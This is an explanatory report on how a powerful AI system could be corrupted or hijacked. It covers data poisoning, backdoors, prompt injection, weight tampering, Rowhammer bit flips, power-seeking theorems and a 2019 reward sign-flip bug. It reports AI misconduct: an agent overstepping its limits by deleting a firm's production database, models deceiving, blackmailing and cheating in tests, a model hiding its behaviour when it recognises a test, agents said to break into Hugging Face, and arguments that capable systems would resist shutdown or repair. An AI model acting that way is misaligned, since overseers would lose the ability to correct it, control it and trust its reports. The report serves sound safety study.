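# How a superintelligent AI system could be corrupted or hijacked and turned against people

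## How a powerful AI system could be turned against people

A computer virus or a technical fault could, in principle, make a very powerful AI system act against people. But a familiar kind of virus would more probably crash the system or steal from it than change its aims, and a random fault would more probably break it. Better ways to turn the system against the people it serves include tampering with the material it learns from or the text it reads while working, and exploiting the permissions someone gave it. Whoever controls the system could also use it to do harm. Even without a virus or an attacker, it may pursue aims its makers never intended.

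Corruption here means any change, accidental or deliberate, that makes a system act against those it should serve.

### Superintelligence and power

A superintelligent AI system is one that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including planning and hacking. AI companies differ on the details, but "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

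Since September 2026 the US government has used the term "Super Intelligence" much more broadly. An order President Donald Trump signed on 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term as everything that US law already calls AI. That law covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set, so an email spam filter arguably qualifies. The order does not change the statute, but it asks the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition. California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old name. Here "superintelligent" has only the narrow meaning.

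An AI system's power is what it can bring about through money, computers, access, weapons or influence, whether people granted these or the system took them. Its power may not match its ability. A mediocre model with the administrator's passwords for a hospital has more power than a brilliant one that only answers questions in a chat window. The same corruption becomes more dangerous as a system gains either power or ability.

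### The parts that can change

Suppose a chain of dental clinics has an AI agent run its servers. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run programs or send messages. This one installs updates, restarts whatever crashes, deletes old files and watches for break-ins. Seven parts of this arrangement could change for the worse.

The first target is the training data, the text and code from which the model learned, much of it from the public internet. Data poisoning means planting harmful examples there. Someone might fill public code sites with samples in which a careful administrator always leaves one particular login open, and the agent might learn to do the same. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a modest real case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model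 DeepSeek R1 learned from. Users could then get past the model's safety rules. An outsider cannot control whether planted text survives the developer's filters. An insider can target the model more precisely, because developers also fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and most of that data is private.

Next is the training code, which scores the model's attempts and adjusts it accordingly. A mistake or malicious edit in this code can teach the model the wrong behavior or ruin the training. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern for writing and altering code that interfered with colleagues' model training. According to 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, a court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract; the company had sought 8 million. The intern admits that he stopped a colleague's programs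 about five times in some ten days, but rejects the word "poisoning". Former colleagues say the disruption lasted four months, according to the news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026) in *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧*, and ByteDance has appealed. The company says the interference affected only internal research and none of its main models. In both sides' accounts, an insider disrupted training runs, and no model came out with a hostile purpose.

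Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights file can run or alter the model. An intruder in the supplier's network could replace the dental agent's weights with an altered version, and the clinics would keep using the agent under the same name.

An attacker can change the system prompt without retraining the model. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user writes to it. The clinics' version might forbid the agent to delete patient records without asking. Anyone who gets into the operator's account can rewrite that instruction in a minute.

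The agent also reads error logs, emails and web pages while it works. Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it, so that the model obeys it as an instruction. Someone with no access to any clinic computer could send the clinics' help desk a complaint containing an instruction for the agent to forward the password file.

Tools and permissions don't change the model, but they determine what its output can do. A real case is close to the dental one. On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports the account of the firm's founder, Jer Crane, that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment,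 ran into a login credential that did not match, and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. The access token it used was meant for a limited job but gave broad rights over the firm's cloud infrastructure, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*. The cloud provider's system did not require confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume. The provider later recovered the data and now holds such deletions for 48 hours before they become final.

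When asked to explain the deletion, the agent generated a confession that it had guessed and had checked nothing. A model generates such text after the event, so it is weak evidence of the cause. The token and the missing confirmation step are a stronger basis for explaining the deletion.

Finally, hardware can fail. Defects or cosmic rays occasionally flip a single bit in a chip's memory. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a hypothetical system whose friendliness depends on one bit, which a stray particle reverses. Current models have no such switch. Their behavior depends on a great many weights at once, so a random flip would more likely have no noticeable effect or garble the output. An attacker who could choose which bits to flip would be a more serious threat.

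### Learned behaviour and program code

Ordinary software follows instructions written by its programmers. A virus adds its own instructions, which a scanner can look for by comparing them with known malicious code or monitoring what they do. Most AI models learn from data instead of following explicit programming (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). Their weights are stored as numbers, so an instruction to open the firewall would not appear there as a line of code.

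Data poisoning leaves little for conventional security tools to flag, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, because the harm becomes part of what the model has learned. The dental agent could contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. It might run the servers well for a year, then switch off the alarms when a certain phrase appears in a log. Testers would see nothing unless they happened to try that phrase. A secret loyalty is a concealed tendency, trained into the model, to advance the interests of one person or group, and it can operate without a trigger.

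Some tampering is detectable. Banerjee and Aarne note that crude edits to the weights, such as setting many of them to zero or adding random noise, leave obvious marks or make the model perform suddenly worse than the copies developers save during training. To detect a swapped file, they recommend checksums, which are short codes computed from a file that change if any part of it changes. But a checksum proves only that the file matches the one the developer approved, so it cannot reveal poisoning that happened before approval. Users need integrity, the assurance that the system is free of secret or unauthorized changes, and for a learned system that assurance must also cover the training data.

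Banerjee and Aarne also distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes the model advance the attacker's interests. They consider sabotage fairly easy to notice because ordinary performance tests detect it, but a subverted model can still score well.

Conventional malware is still a threat because the agent runs on conventional computers. A malicious program on the clinics' machines could copy the agent's weights, rewrite its system prompt or feed it false readings. A worm, which is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, could spread to every clinic and do the same.

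### Malfunction, hijacking, misuse and misalignment

A malfunction is unintended corruption caused by a fault in code, hardware or training. For example, a bug could make full disks look empty to an AI agent at a dental office, leading it to wipe ten years of X-rays.

Hijacking is corruption by an outsider who makes the system serve their own ends. For example, a thief could hide instructions in an email that cause an AI agent to send the thief patient files.

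Misuse occurs when the people who control an uncorrupted AI system use it to cause harm. For example, the clinics' owner might order the agent to search the staff's private messages for anyone who wants to form a union, and the agent would do so efficiently.

A system is misaligned when it pursues aims its makers did not intend, with no attacker involved. For example, an agent rewarded in training for keeping servers running might do that job well but lock out the technicians who come to switch them off for repairs.

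Other writers divide these risks differently. Bengio and colleagues count loss of control over AI among the risks from malfunctions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), sorts risks partly by who has bad intent: the user in misuse, the AI system in misalignment, and nobody in mistakes, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. The paper treats misuse as harm against the developer's wishes, which suits a company planning its defences against customers but leaves out the case in which the developer is the wrongdoer. Banerjee and Aarne address that case, noting that senior executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

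Solving misalignment would not stop people from misusing AI. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that a capable system that faithfully follows human goals creates a substantial risk of catastrophe because the people directing it could misuse it, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. They add that some methods could, in principle, reduce misalignment without making misuse easier.

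Real cases can fit more than one definition. Suppose an engineer at the firm that supplies the dental agent secretly trains a backdoor into it for a foreign intelligence service. This looks like misuse because the engineer is authorized to work on the model, and like hijacking because the beneficiary is an outsider. To the clinics, it might look like misalignment, because the agent works against them and no one has broken in. The most useful test is whether those entitled to control the system agreed to the change. The supplier did not, so this is hijacking with inside help. If the supplier's directors had ordered the backdoor, it would be misuse by the supplier, though the clinics would be no better off.

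The publicly known insider cases don't involve planting a backdoor in a model. A US jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and of stealing AI trade secrets, according to ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage*. He copied documents but did not alter any model. US authorities have also charged an OpenAI employee over a recording device in a conference room, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. His lawyer stresses that the charge concerns only the recording, not trade secrets or work as a foreign agent. These cases make it credible that outsiders can benefit from people inside AI companies, though planting a backdoor that survives testing is harder than copying files.

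| What changes | Who or what could change it | In training or in use |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Outsiders who publish poisoned text; insiders with access to private data | Training |
| Training code | A careless or malicious employee; an intruder | Training |
| Weights | An insider, a thief, or anyone with a copy of the file | Either |
| System prompt | The operator, or an intruder in the operator's account | Use |
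| What the system reads | Anyone who can put text in front of it | Use |
| Tools and permissions | The operator, often by oversight | Use |
| Hardware | Defects, cosmic rays, a saboteur | Either |
| No part; training itself produced the wrong aims | Nobody on purpose | Training, though it may show only in use |

### An early sorting by cause

Yampolskiy's 2015 paper, which he believed to be the first systematic attempt of its kind, sorted dangerous AI in a similar way. It identified eight pathways by combining when a system became dangerous, before or after its release, with four possible causes: deliberate human action, mistakes, the system's environment, and changes the system made to itself. Sabotage by a staff member, "a programmer, tester, even janitor", is a deliberate cause before release. Deliberate causes after release include computer viruses and a hacker who flips one sign in a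 system's goal, so that it maximizes cancer cases instead of curing them. The cosmic ray is an environmental cause.

He considered the film plot, in which machines become self-aware and rebel, probably the least likely pathway, and repeated the point for general readers in The Conversation's *Fighting malevolent AI*. In his view, the most dangerous system is one built to be malevolent, because its designer can deliberately include every other kind of fault. That is a fair argument about how bad the worst case could be, but it doesn't measure how often anyone will try or succeed, and he bases his ranking on reasoning rather than counts of incidents. The ranking also fits poorly with another passage in the same paper, where he calls a system that repeatedly improves itself one of the most likely origins of superintelligence and warns that it might drop its built-in rules and pursue its own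 goals.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) used his scheme as the starting point for classifying 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. The revised scheme records separately whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after release. As the frameworks describe them, 42 per cent of the risks are caused by AI systems and 38 per cent by human decisions. These percentages count published descriptions of risks and do not measure how often each kind of harm occurs. Much of the remainder was classed as "Other" because the source was unclear or lay in the interaction between people and machines.

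## Why ability and power make a corrupted system more dangerous

A faulty spam filter can lose some mail before somebody notices and fixes it. The fear about a superintelligent system is that it could do far more than its makers planned, and that nobody would fix it in time. The argument for that fear has four premises:

1. A system may come to act on a goal nobody intended.
2. For most such goals, staying switched on and gaining resources would help.
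3. A system far abler than people could get those things even if people objected.
4. People might not notice and correct it in time.

A "goal" here is whatever outcome the system's actions steadily push towards. The argument needs all four premises to be true, but it doesn't need the system to have feelings or a grudge. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, ends up with about 41 per cent for all four. Deliberate corruption raises that figure, because a hijacker who plants a goal makes the first premise true.

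### Where an unintended goal could come from

An AI model can develop harmful goals even though companies train it to do what people ask. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, responds to the objection that a language model is no more likely to turn on people than a Roomba is. He answers that companies have already seen deception, blackmail and cheating from their models in tests, and that training is closer to growing something than to building it. A software fault has also reversed a model's goal, and narrow training has made models harmful in areas far from what they were trained on.

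Bengio argues in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that a gap in power can amplify even a slight mismatch between the goal people intend and the goal they give an AI system. He compares AI systems with corporations. Society wants companies to provide useful goods without hurting anyone, but that is hard to write down, so it tells them to maximize profit within the law. A small firm with that instruction mostly sells things people want. A very powerful firm with the same instruction can find more loopholes, such as lobbying to change the law, or polluting and paying the fine because that is cheaper than not polluting.

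### Why different goals lead to the same steps

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and keep others from modifying their goals. He expected these "drives" to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), an essay on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a robot built to play chess. It needs computing power and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it would develop subgoals to get both. It could also guard against damage by spreading out copies of itself.

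In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) divided the idea into two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so a brilliant system could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on one island. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents would pursue them. One is staying in existence, since an agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for it by still being around. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for these goals because it suggests an inner urge, but people file tax returns without any such urge, because not filing causes trouble for nearly everything else they want.

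A toy example shows why a system might tend to avoid being switched off. The system can let people switch it off, which leads to one end state, or stay on, which leaves three other end states open to it. Its goal is chosen at random by giving each of the four end states a score between 0 and 1, with no state favoured. The system aims for the state with the highest score, and each state is equally likely to have it, so the system prefers staying on three times in four. If staying on left 99 end states open, it would prefer staying on 99 times in 100.

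In this calculation, the preference for staying on comes entirely from the options it leaves open, not from any value placed on survival itself. A more capable system has more of those options. If the system could bring about only one outcome while it was on, it would be as likely to prefer being shut down as staying on.

The example leaves out what the system would lose by resisting shutdown and how much it would gain. If its goal scores the best outcome at 0.90 and being switched off at 0.89, the system has little reason to resist. A system that is unsure what people want may also do better by letting them switch it off.

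### What Turner and colleagues proved

The toy example depends on drawing scores at random. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) avoids that assumption. It uses Markov decision processes, which are model worlds with a finite list of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

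Turner and colleagues considered every way of assigning a given set of rewards to the states. In the toy example, four different scores can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The top score lands on "off" in 6 of them, so staying on is best in the other 18. They proved that something similar holds in much larger worlds with certain symmetries. Roughly, if the long-run outcomes available from one choice include a copy of those available from another, the first choice is better for at least as many orderings as the second. Shutdown is usually the choice with fewer outcomes because it is a single state with no way out. For an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward, avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for most reward functions.

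They also gave a definition of power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In symbols, the power of a state *s* is

(1 − γ)/γ × the average, over possible goals, of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from that state, and R(*s*) is the reward for the starting state itself, which the agent didn't choose. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a state with no way out has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. In the toy example, a system that is still on and can reach three lasting states has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

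"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses Pac-Man as an example. It keeps the game's rules but drops the score, so any outcome might be the valuable one. A player caught by a ghost reaches one "game over" state, while a player that stays alive can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour not dying immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

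The proof covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Real trained systems are rarely optimal, and Turner and colleagues describe applying the result to real machines as an extrapolation. They also wrote that they did not yet formally understand when such policies would disempower others. Turner has since argued that reward is not what trained systems optimize, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies that caution to these theorems. It also cites 2023 work by Krakovna and Kramar that extends the analysis to goals a system learns in training.

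### The objection that real goals are not random

Designers choose goals with care, so we may learn little about real systems' goals from a count over every possible goal. Turner and colleagues raise this point, but reply that designers may still find it hard to specify goals that don't reward harmful power-seeking.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow calls a similar worry fair but sets it aside, assuming for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's goals might as well be random. His conclusion is much weaker than Bostrom's. In a one-off choice between two acts, a random goal is as likely to favour one as the other. With more acts, or a series of decisions, he finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present goals, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

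The toy example shows the last of these, and Gallow gives his own version. In it, an agent can each day either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. An agent with a random goal will almost certainly prefer to wait on the first day, because only one prize is available then and all the others come later.

But he shows that keeping choices open can differ from staying alive. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette leaves more later choices open, and a random goal is more likely to favour it.

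Gallow also distinguishes what would help an agent from what it would be rational for the agent to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people with most things, yet few people try to become billionaires, because it would take more effort than they are willing to make. A machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail at that goal if it stopped to gather resources. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, questions the step in Bostrom's thesis from what is helpful to what is rational to pursue.

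These objections weaken the claim that nearly any goal leads to a struggle with people. They do less to weaken the narrower claim that a system has a reason to gain resources when it has a long-range goal, many options and easy ways to get them. AI companies are trying to build systems that work alone on long and varied tasks, and such systems would fit that description better than one that delivers milk.

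### Objectives that designers try to get right

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) considers objectives that somebody has tried to write well. The designer has true preferences about outcomes but can give the agent only an approximation of them, such as a scoring rule learned from people's choices between pairs of examples. The agent then learns how the world works and carries out the plan that scores highest under that approximation.

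Under one definition, a result is catastrophic when its value falls below a threshold set between two baselines. The higher baseline is the value of the result from a system that knows nothing, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The lower one is the value of the result from a highly capable system pursuing an arbitrary goal, which might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

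To stay above the threshold, they proved, the designer must supply at least this much information about the true preferences:

bits needed ≥ D ÷ *p*

Here *p* is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome it aims at. D measures how far the designer's safety threshold lies above what an arbitrary goal would achieve, so it grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The formula divides by *p* because a good outcome the designer names may turn out to be impossible, and the designer then has to name others until one is achievable.

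For example, in the simplest case Marklund and colleagues consider, if one outcome in 1,000 is acceptable and the designer wants an acceptable result at least half the time, D is about 4 bits. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the designer must supply about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to require far more. For an AI agent that maintains a company's software, one outcome is a whole future record of requests, data and logs. They suggest that describing it might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions. These are rough guesses, and how much the theorem matters in practice depends on them.

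The result also needs several conditions:

- The designer fixes the objective in advance, and it scores only outcomes, never the actions that lead to them.
- The agent is capable enough to find the plan that scores highest.
- The designer's true scores for different outcomes are unrelated, so learning that one outcome is bad teaches nothing about any other. What the agent can achieve is also unrelated to what the designer values.

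The least realistic condition is that the scores of different outcomes are unrelated, since anyone who knows that one blackout is bad can guess that the next one is too. Marklund and colleagues therefore proved a second version in which the outcomes within each group have the same value. If similar outcomes are about equally achievable, the requirement is only slightly smaller in this version.

The paper gives the example of an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards it for fewer outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Both scores improve, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. A clumsy agent would probably never have got a change accepted, and under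 the paper's conditions simple or random behaviour is safe. Designers can patch any failure they have seen, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

Limiting the agent can therefore help. Under a mild condition, Marklund and colleagues proved that however little information the designer can give, some objective and some limit on how hard the agent pursues it will do better than a system given no information. They leave open what happens if people keep correcting the objective while the agent works, and whether the result applies to models whose weights stay fixed after training, as in most AI systems in use. Such models don't explicitly maximize anything once deployed, though they might behave as if they did.

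### Power granted and power taken

The third premise is about a system taking power. Amodei thinks the best counterargument is that an AI system has no body. He replies that it could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or design new robots, and that people already do work for others they have never met. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", perhaps 50 million of them, taking ten actions for every one that a person takes.

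Amodei doubts that other AI systems would hold such a system in check the way people check one another. Companies share training methods and may build on a few underlying models, so many systems could fail in the same way at once. His arguments make a seizure of power conceivable but don't show that it would be easy, and he notes that the speed of the physical world may limit what a fast-thinking system can do. Smaller seizures have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

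A system without superior ability can still do serious harm if people give it enough power. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US share-trading firm, lost over 400 million dollars in about 45 minutes. Its technicians had put new trading software on seven servers but missed an eighth, where a reused setting activated old code that the firm had stopped using years earlier. That code kept sending orders to the market without registering that earlier ones had been filled. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, and the old code began to run there too.

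The old code did its damage without a plan or a model of the world. It had the firm's authority to trade, and it worked faster than people could find the fault. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also used permissions that somebody had left too broad.

Knight's staff could at least end the losses by stopping the trading system, because the code didn't hide its trades or copy itself elsewhere. A far more capable system with the same authority and a corrupted goal might do both. An owner can limit the power they grant a system with spending caps, narrow permissions and confirmation steps, as Knight could have done with a limit on total orders. But these limits don't stop a system from taking more power by getting around them, so anyone relying on them has to judge how good the system is at breaking in.

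### Noticing in time, and goals that resist repair

AI companies test their models before release, but Amodei doesn't think this reliably answers the fourth premise. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered the internal workings of a test model so that it treated a test as real, it behaved worse. Good test results may therefore show only how a model behaves when it detects a test.

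A capable system might also resist correction. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. He considers keeping goals more basic than survival for software, which can move between machines or run as many copies. Losing one copy may matter little to such a system, but changing the goal in every copy would leave none pursuing the original one.

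The same tendency to resist retraining can protect people or endanger them. Suppose the dental clinics' AI agent were far more capable and its goal were to keep patient records private. It would resist a thief who tried to retrain it to sell the records, because after retraining it would no longer protect them. Now suppose poisoned training data had already given it the goal of passing records to the thief. It would resist the supplier's attempt to repair it, because after the repair it would no longer pass on the records. An attacker therefore gains most by corrupting the model early, while the developer can still change it freely, because the agent would later resist attempts to undo the corruption.

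Bostrom lists exceptions to the tendency of agents to preserve their goals. An agent might change its goals to win the trust of partners, or because it has a goal about what kind of agent to be. It might also drop part of a goal if storing that part takes more resources than its likely importance justifies.

Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. In his example, an agent can keep its goals and then choose between two prizes, or accept new goals that will make it choose the first prize. Keeping its goals leaves two possible outcomes and changing them leaves one, so if each outcome gets an independent random score, the agent prefers to keep its goals two times in three. Gallow warns that the odds depend on the decision the agent faces.

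Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author disagree, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality, the skill of choosing good means to one's ends, doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a perfectly rational system could accept repair, but we still wouldn't know whether a system produced by ordinary training would.

### Between inevitable and impossible

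Amodei rejects the view that training a system on many tasks where power helps will teach it to seek power everywhere, and so make catastrophe inevitable. He thinks this view mistakes a loose argument about incentives for proof and assumes that the system single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers find that models are messier than that and pick up many humanlike characters, or "personas", from the text they learn from.

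Amodei defends a more moderate version of the argument. He says that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and that some of these behaviours will be coherent, persistent and destructive. A model might absorb science fiction about machines that rebel, or carry a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals. Neither case begins with a calculation that power is useful, so Gallow's objections don't apply. Amodei gives no probability, saying only that the risk is real and measurable. He also runs a company that sells these systems, which gives him an interest in the conclusion that the danger is serious but manageable.

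Gallow doubts that anyone can identify the dangers of AI by armchair reasoning, and wants careful empirical work on what desires future systems are likely to have, if any. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, also notes that the evidence is limited, but regards tendencies such as self-preservation as features to manage, because they follow from giving a system a long-range task.

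Much of the evidence so far comes from laboratory experiments. Critics call these entrapment because researchers build a situation that invites bad behaviour and then report it. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. In one Anthropic experiment, which used the company's real training environments, a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks went on to behave destructively in other ways.

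## A software fault that reversed a model's goal

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training a language model to continue stories in a cheerful way, but a programming mistake made it learn to write sexually explicit text instead. Nobody attacked the model, and its English stayed fluent. The researchers described the mistake in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019).

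### Training a model on human ratings

The team started from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which could already continue a passage in English. Nobody can write a formula for happy prose, so they built a score from people's choices among sample continuations.

1. The model wrote four continuations for each of several thousand passages from novels. Paid raters picked the most positive and happy one.
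2. The team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. It gives any continuation a score, which is higher the more likely raters are to choose that text.
3. The first model then wrote about two million more continuations. The reward model scored them, and the training program adjusted the first model's weights to make high-scoring text more likely.

After training on about 5,000 human choices, the model wrote cheerful continuations that raters preferred to the original's 88 per cent of the time, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

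The reward model learned from ordinary prose, so its scores for very strange text mean little. A model trained only to raise the score will find strange text that scores well. In a trial with a stand-in scorer trained on Amazon reviews, for example, the model ended up writing strings such as "easily easily easily!", which the scorer rated 99.97 per cent positive.

To prevent this, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from normal text:

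total = score − β × ln(*p*_new ÷ *p*_old)

Here *p*_new is the probability that the model in training gives to a continuation, *p*_old is the probability the original model gave it, and β sets the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The logarithm is 1 if the new model is about 2.7 times as likely as the old one to write some text, and 12 if it is about 160,000 times as likely. The penalty is therefore largest for text that the original model would almost never have written.

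### What the sign error did

While reorganizing its code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, according to the paper, but the bug also flipped the sign of the drift penalty. Training therefore pushed the model towards the lowest-rated text while still keeping it close to natural English.

The paper doesn't include the faulty line of code, but its description fits a bug that made the program minimize the total instead of maximizing it and also changed the minus sign before the penalty to a plus. Together, these changes would make the program favor low scores while still keeping the penalty low. The example below uses invented numbers, with β set to 1, for a passage in which a constable looks up from his desk.

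| Continuation | Score | Drift | Correct total (score − drift) | Whole total reversed (drift − score) | The 2019 bug (−score − drift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He smiles and offers the visitors tea | 3 | 1 | **2** | −2 | −4 |
| He makes a sexually explicit remark | −4 | 2 | −6 | 6 | **2** |
| "Easily tightly instantly easily!" | 4 | 12 | −8 | **8** | −16 |

The tea wins when the total is calculated correctly. Without the drift penalty, the gibberish would beat it 4 to 3. The gibberish also wins if the whole total is reversed, because drifting then earns points. Under the 2019 bug, the explicit remark wins because it has the worst score of any text that still reads as English.

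Explicit text had the worst scores because raters had been told to treat sexually explicit or offensive content as strongly negative and never choose it, however cheerful it was. The model quickly learned to write only explicit text, even after an innocent opening. The researchers were asleep while it trained and found out when the run had finished. They suggested copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the assembly line report a problem and stop the line, so that any rater could halt a bad run.

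Ziegler and colleagues called the result "maximally bad output". It was the worst text on a scale that measured the mood of short pieces of fiction, and the model could only write text. But the method spread, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a 2022 paper on InstructGPT, describes applying the same combination of human rankings, a learned score and a drift penalty to a model meant to follow all kinds of instructions.

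### Faults that degrade and faults that redirect

Most faults in AI systems make the system worse at everything, but a few redirect an ability that still works. The second kind is like typing the wrong address into a car's navigation device, which then gives excellent directions to the wrong house.

A fault can redirect a system to a different goal only if it changes what counts as success and leaves nearly everything else alone. A complicated system can break in many more ways than it can be redirected. In 2019, a few symbols in the training code determined what counted as success, and training spread the mistake in them through the model's weights.

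Performance tests can miss accidental redirection as well as deliberate subversion. The 2019 model would have passed a test of English fluency, although anyone who read a page of its output would have seen the problem. A reversal that made an AI financial adviser's recommendations slightly worse for the client would be much harder to spot.

In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, contributors to an online forum argued over what the 2019 bug implies for far more capable systems. One estimated a chance of under one in a million that a system trained from scratch on a reversed objective would kill everyone before people noticed. This contributor thought such a system would probably fail to learn anything, as had happened many times in their own work. Another first estimated about 1 in 3,000, then lowered that tenfold, but still thought the risk deserved more attention because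 the bug had already occurred at a major AI company. These estimates are informal guesses and should be given little weight.

The argument about learning from scratch doesn't cover the 2019 case, since GPT-2 could already write well when the faulty training began. AI companies still train their assistants by adjusting models that are already capable. Another contributor asked whether a reversed system might hide the change until its release, and someone replied that deception takes time to learn. That is less reassuring if the model can already deceive when this stage of training starts. A more reliable reassurance is that a reversed score shows up in the output early, so people who are awake and reading samples can stop the run.

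### What a flipped bit does

Yampolskiy's cosmic ray would cause the same kind of sign error through hardware. In real models, a single flipped bit can do a lot of damage without reversing the model's goal.

Language models commonly store each weight in 16 bits. One bit gives the sign, five give the exponent, which sets the number's size like the power of ten in scientific notation, and ten give the digits. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) uses a weight of −0.1094 as an example. Flipping one of its digit bits changes it to about −0.117, while flipping the top exponent bit changes it to −7,168. Flipping the sign bit would change it to +0.1094, which reverses only one number among billions and leaves the model's goal unchanged.

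In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) caused such flips on a graphics chip, the kind that runs most AI models. They used an attack called Rowhammer. Memory cells hold bits as electric charge, and a program that reads certain rows of cells very rapidly can make charge leak from a neighbouring row until a bit there changes. The researchers attacked four sections of memory on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation chip, for about 30 hours each and found eight vulnerable bits.

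They then used some of those flips against five image-recognition models. Flipping the top exponent bit of one weight cut average accuracy from 71 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, and one model fell from 80 per cent to 0.02. These models choose among 1,000 categories, so blind guessing would score 0.1 per cent. Flips in the digit bits left the average almost unchanged, at 71.24 per cent compared with 71.26 before. Each figure is the worst of 50 attempts, though eight were usually enough to ruin a model's accuracy. The chip's error correction was switched off, and the same attack produced no flips on a server chip or a laptop chip.

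None of the flips in this experiment redirected a model. A model that guesses at random is useful to no one, and its owner would soon notice.

Accidental faults happen too, especially in large training runs. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's report of six interruptions from undetected calculation errors in 54 days of training, and Google's estimate that such errors occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. The study also simulated lasting chip defects in 7,664 training runs. The models tolerated rare errors, but errors in some critical circuits wrecked training even at moderate rates. *TrainSDC* (2026) found that the errors causing the largest immediate disturbance aren't always the most harmful, because some errors fade as training continues while others do lasting damage. Both studies measured the quality of the trained model, which is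 a good way to detect degradation but could easily miss a changed goal.
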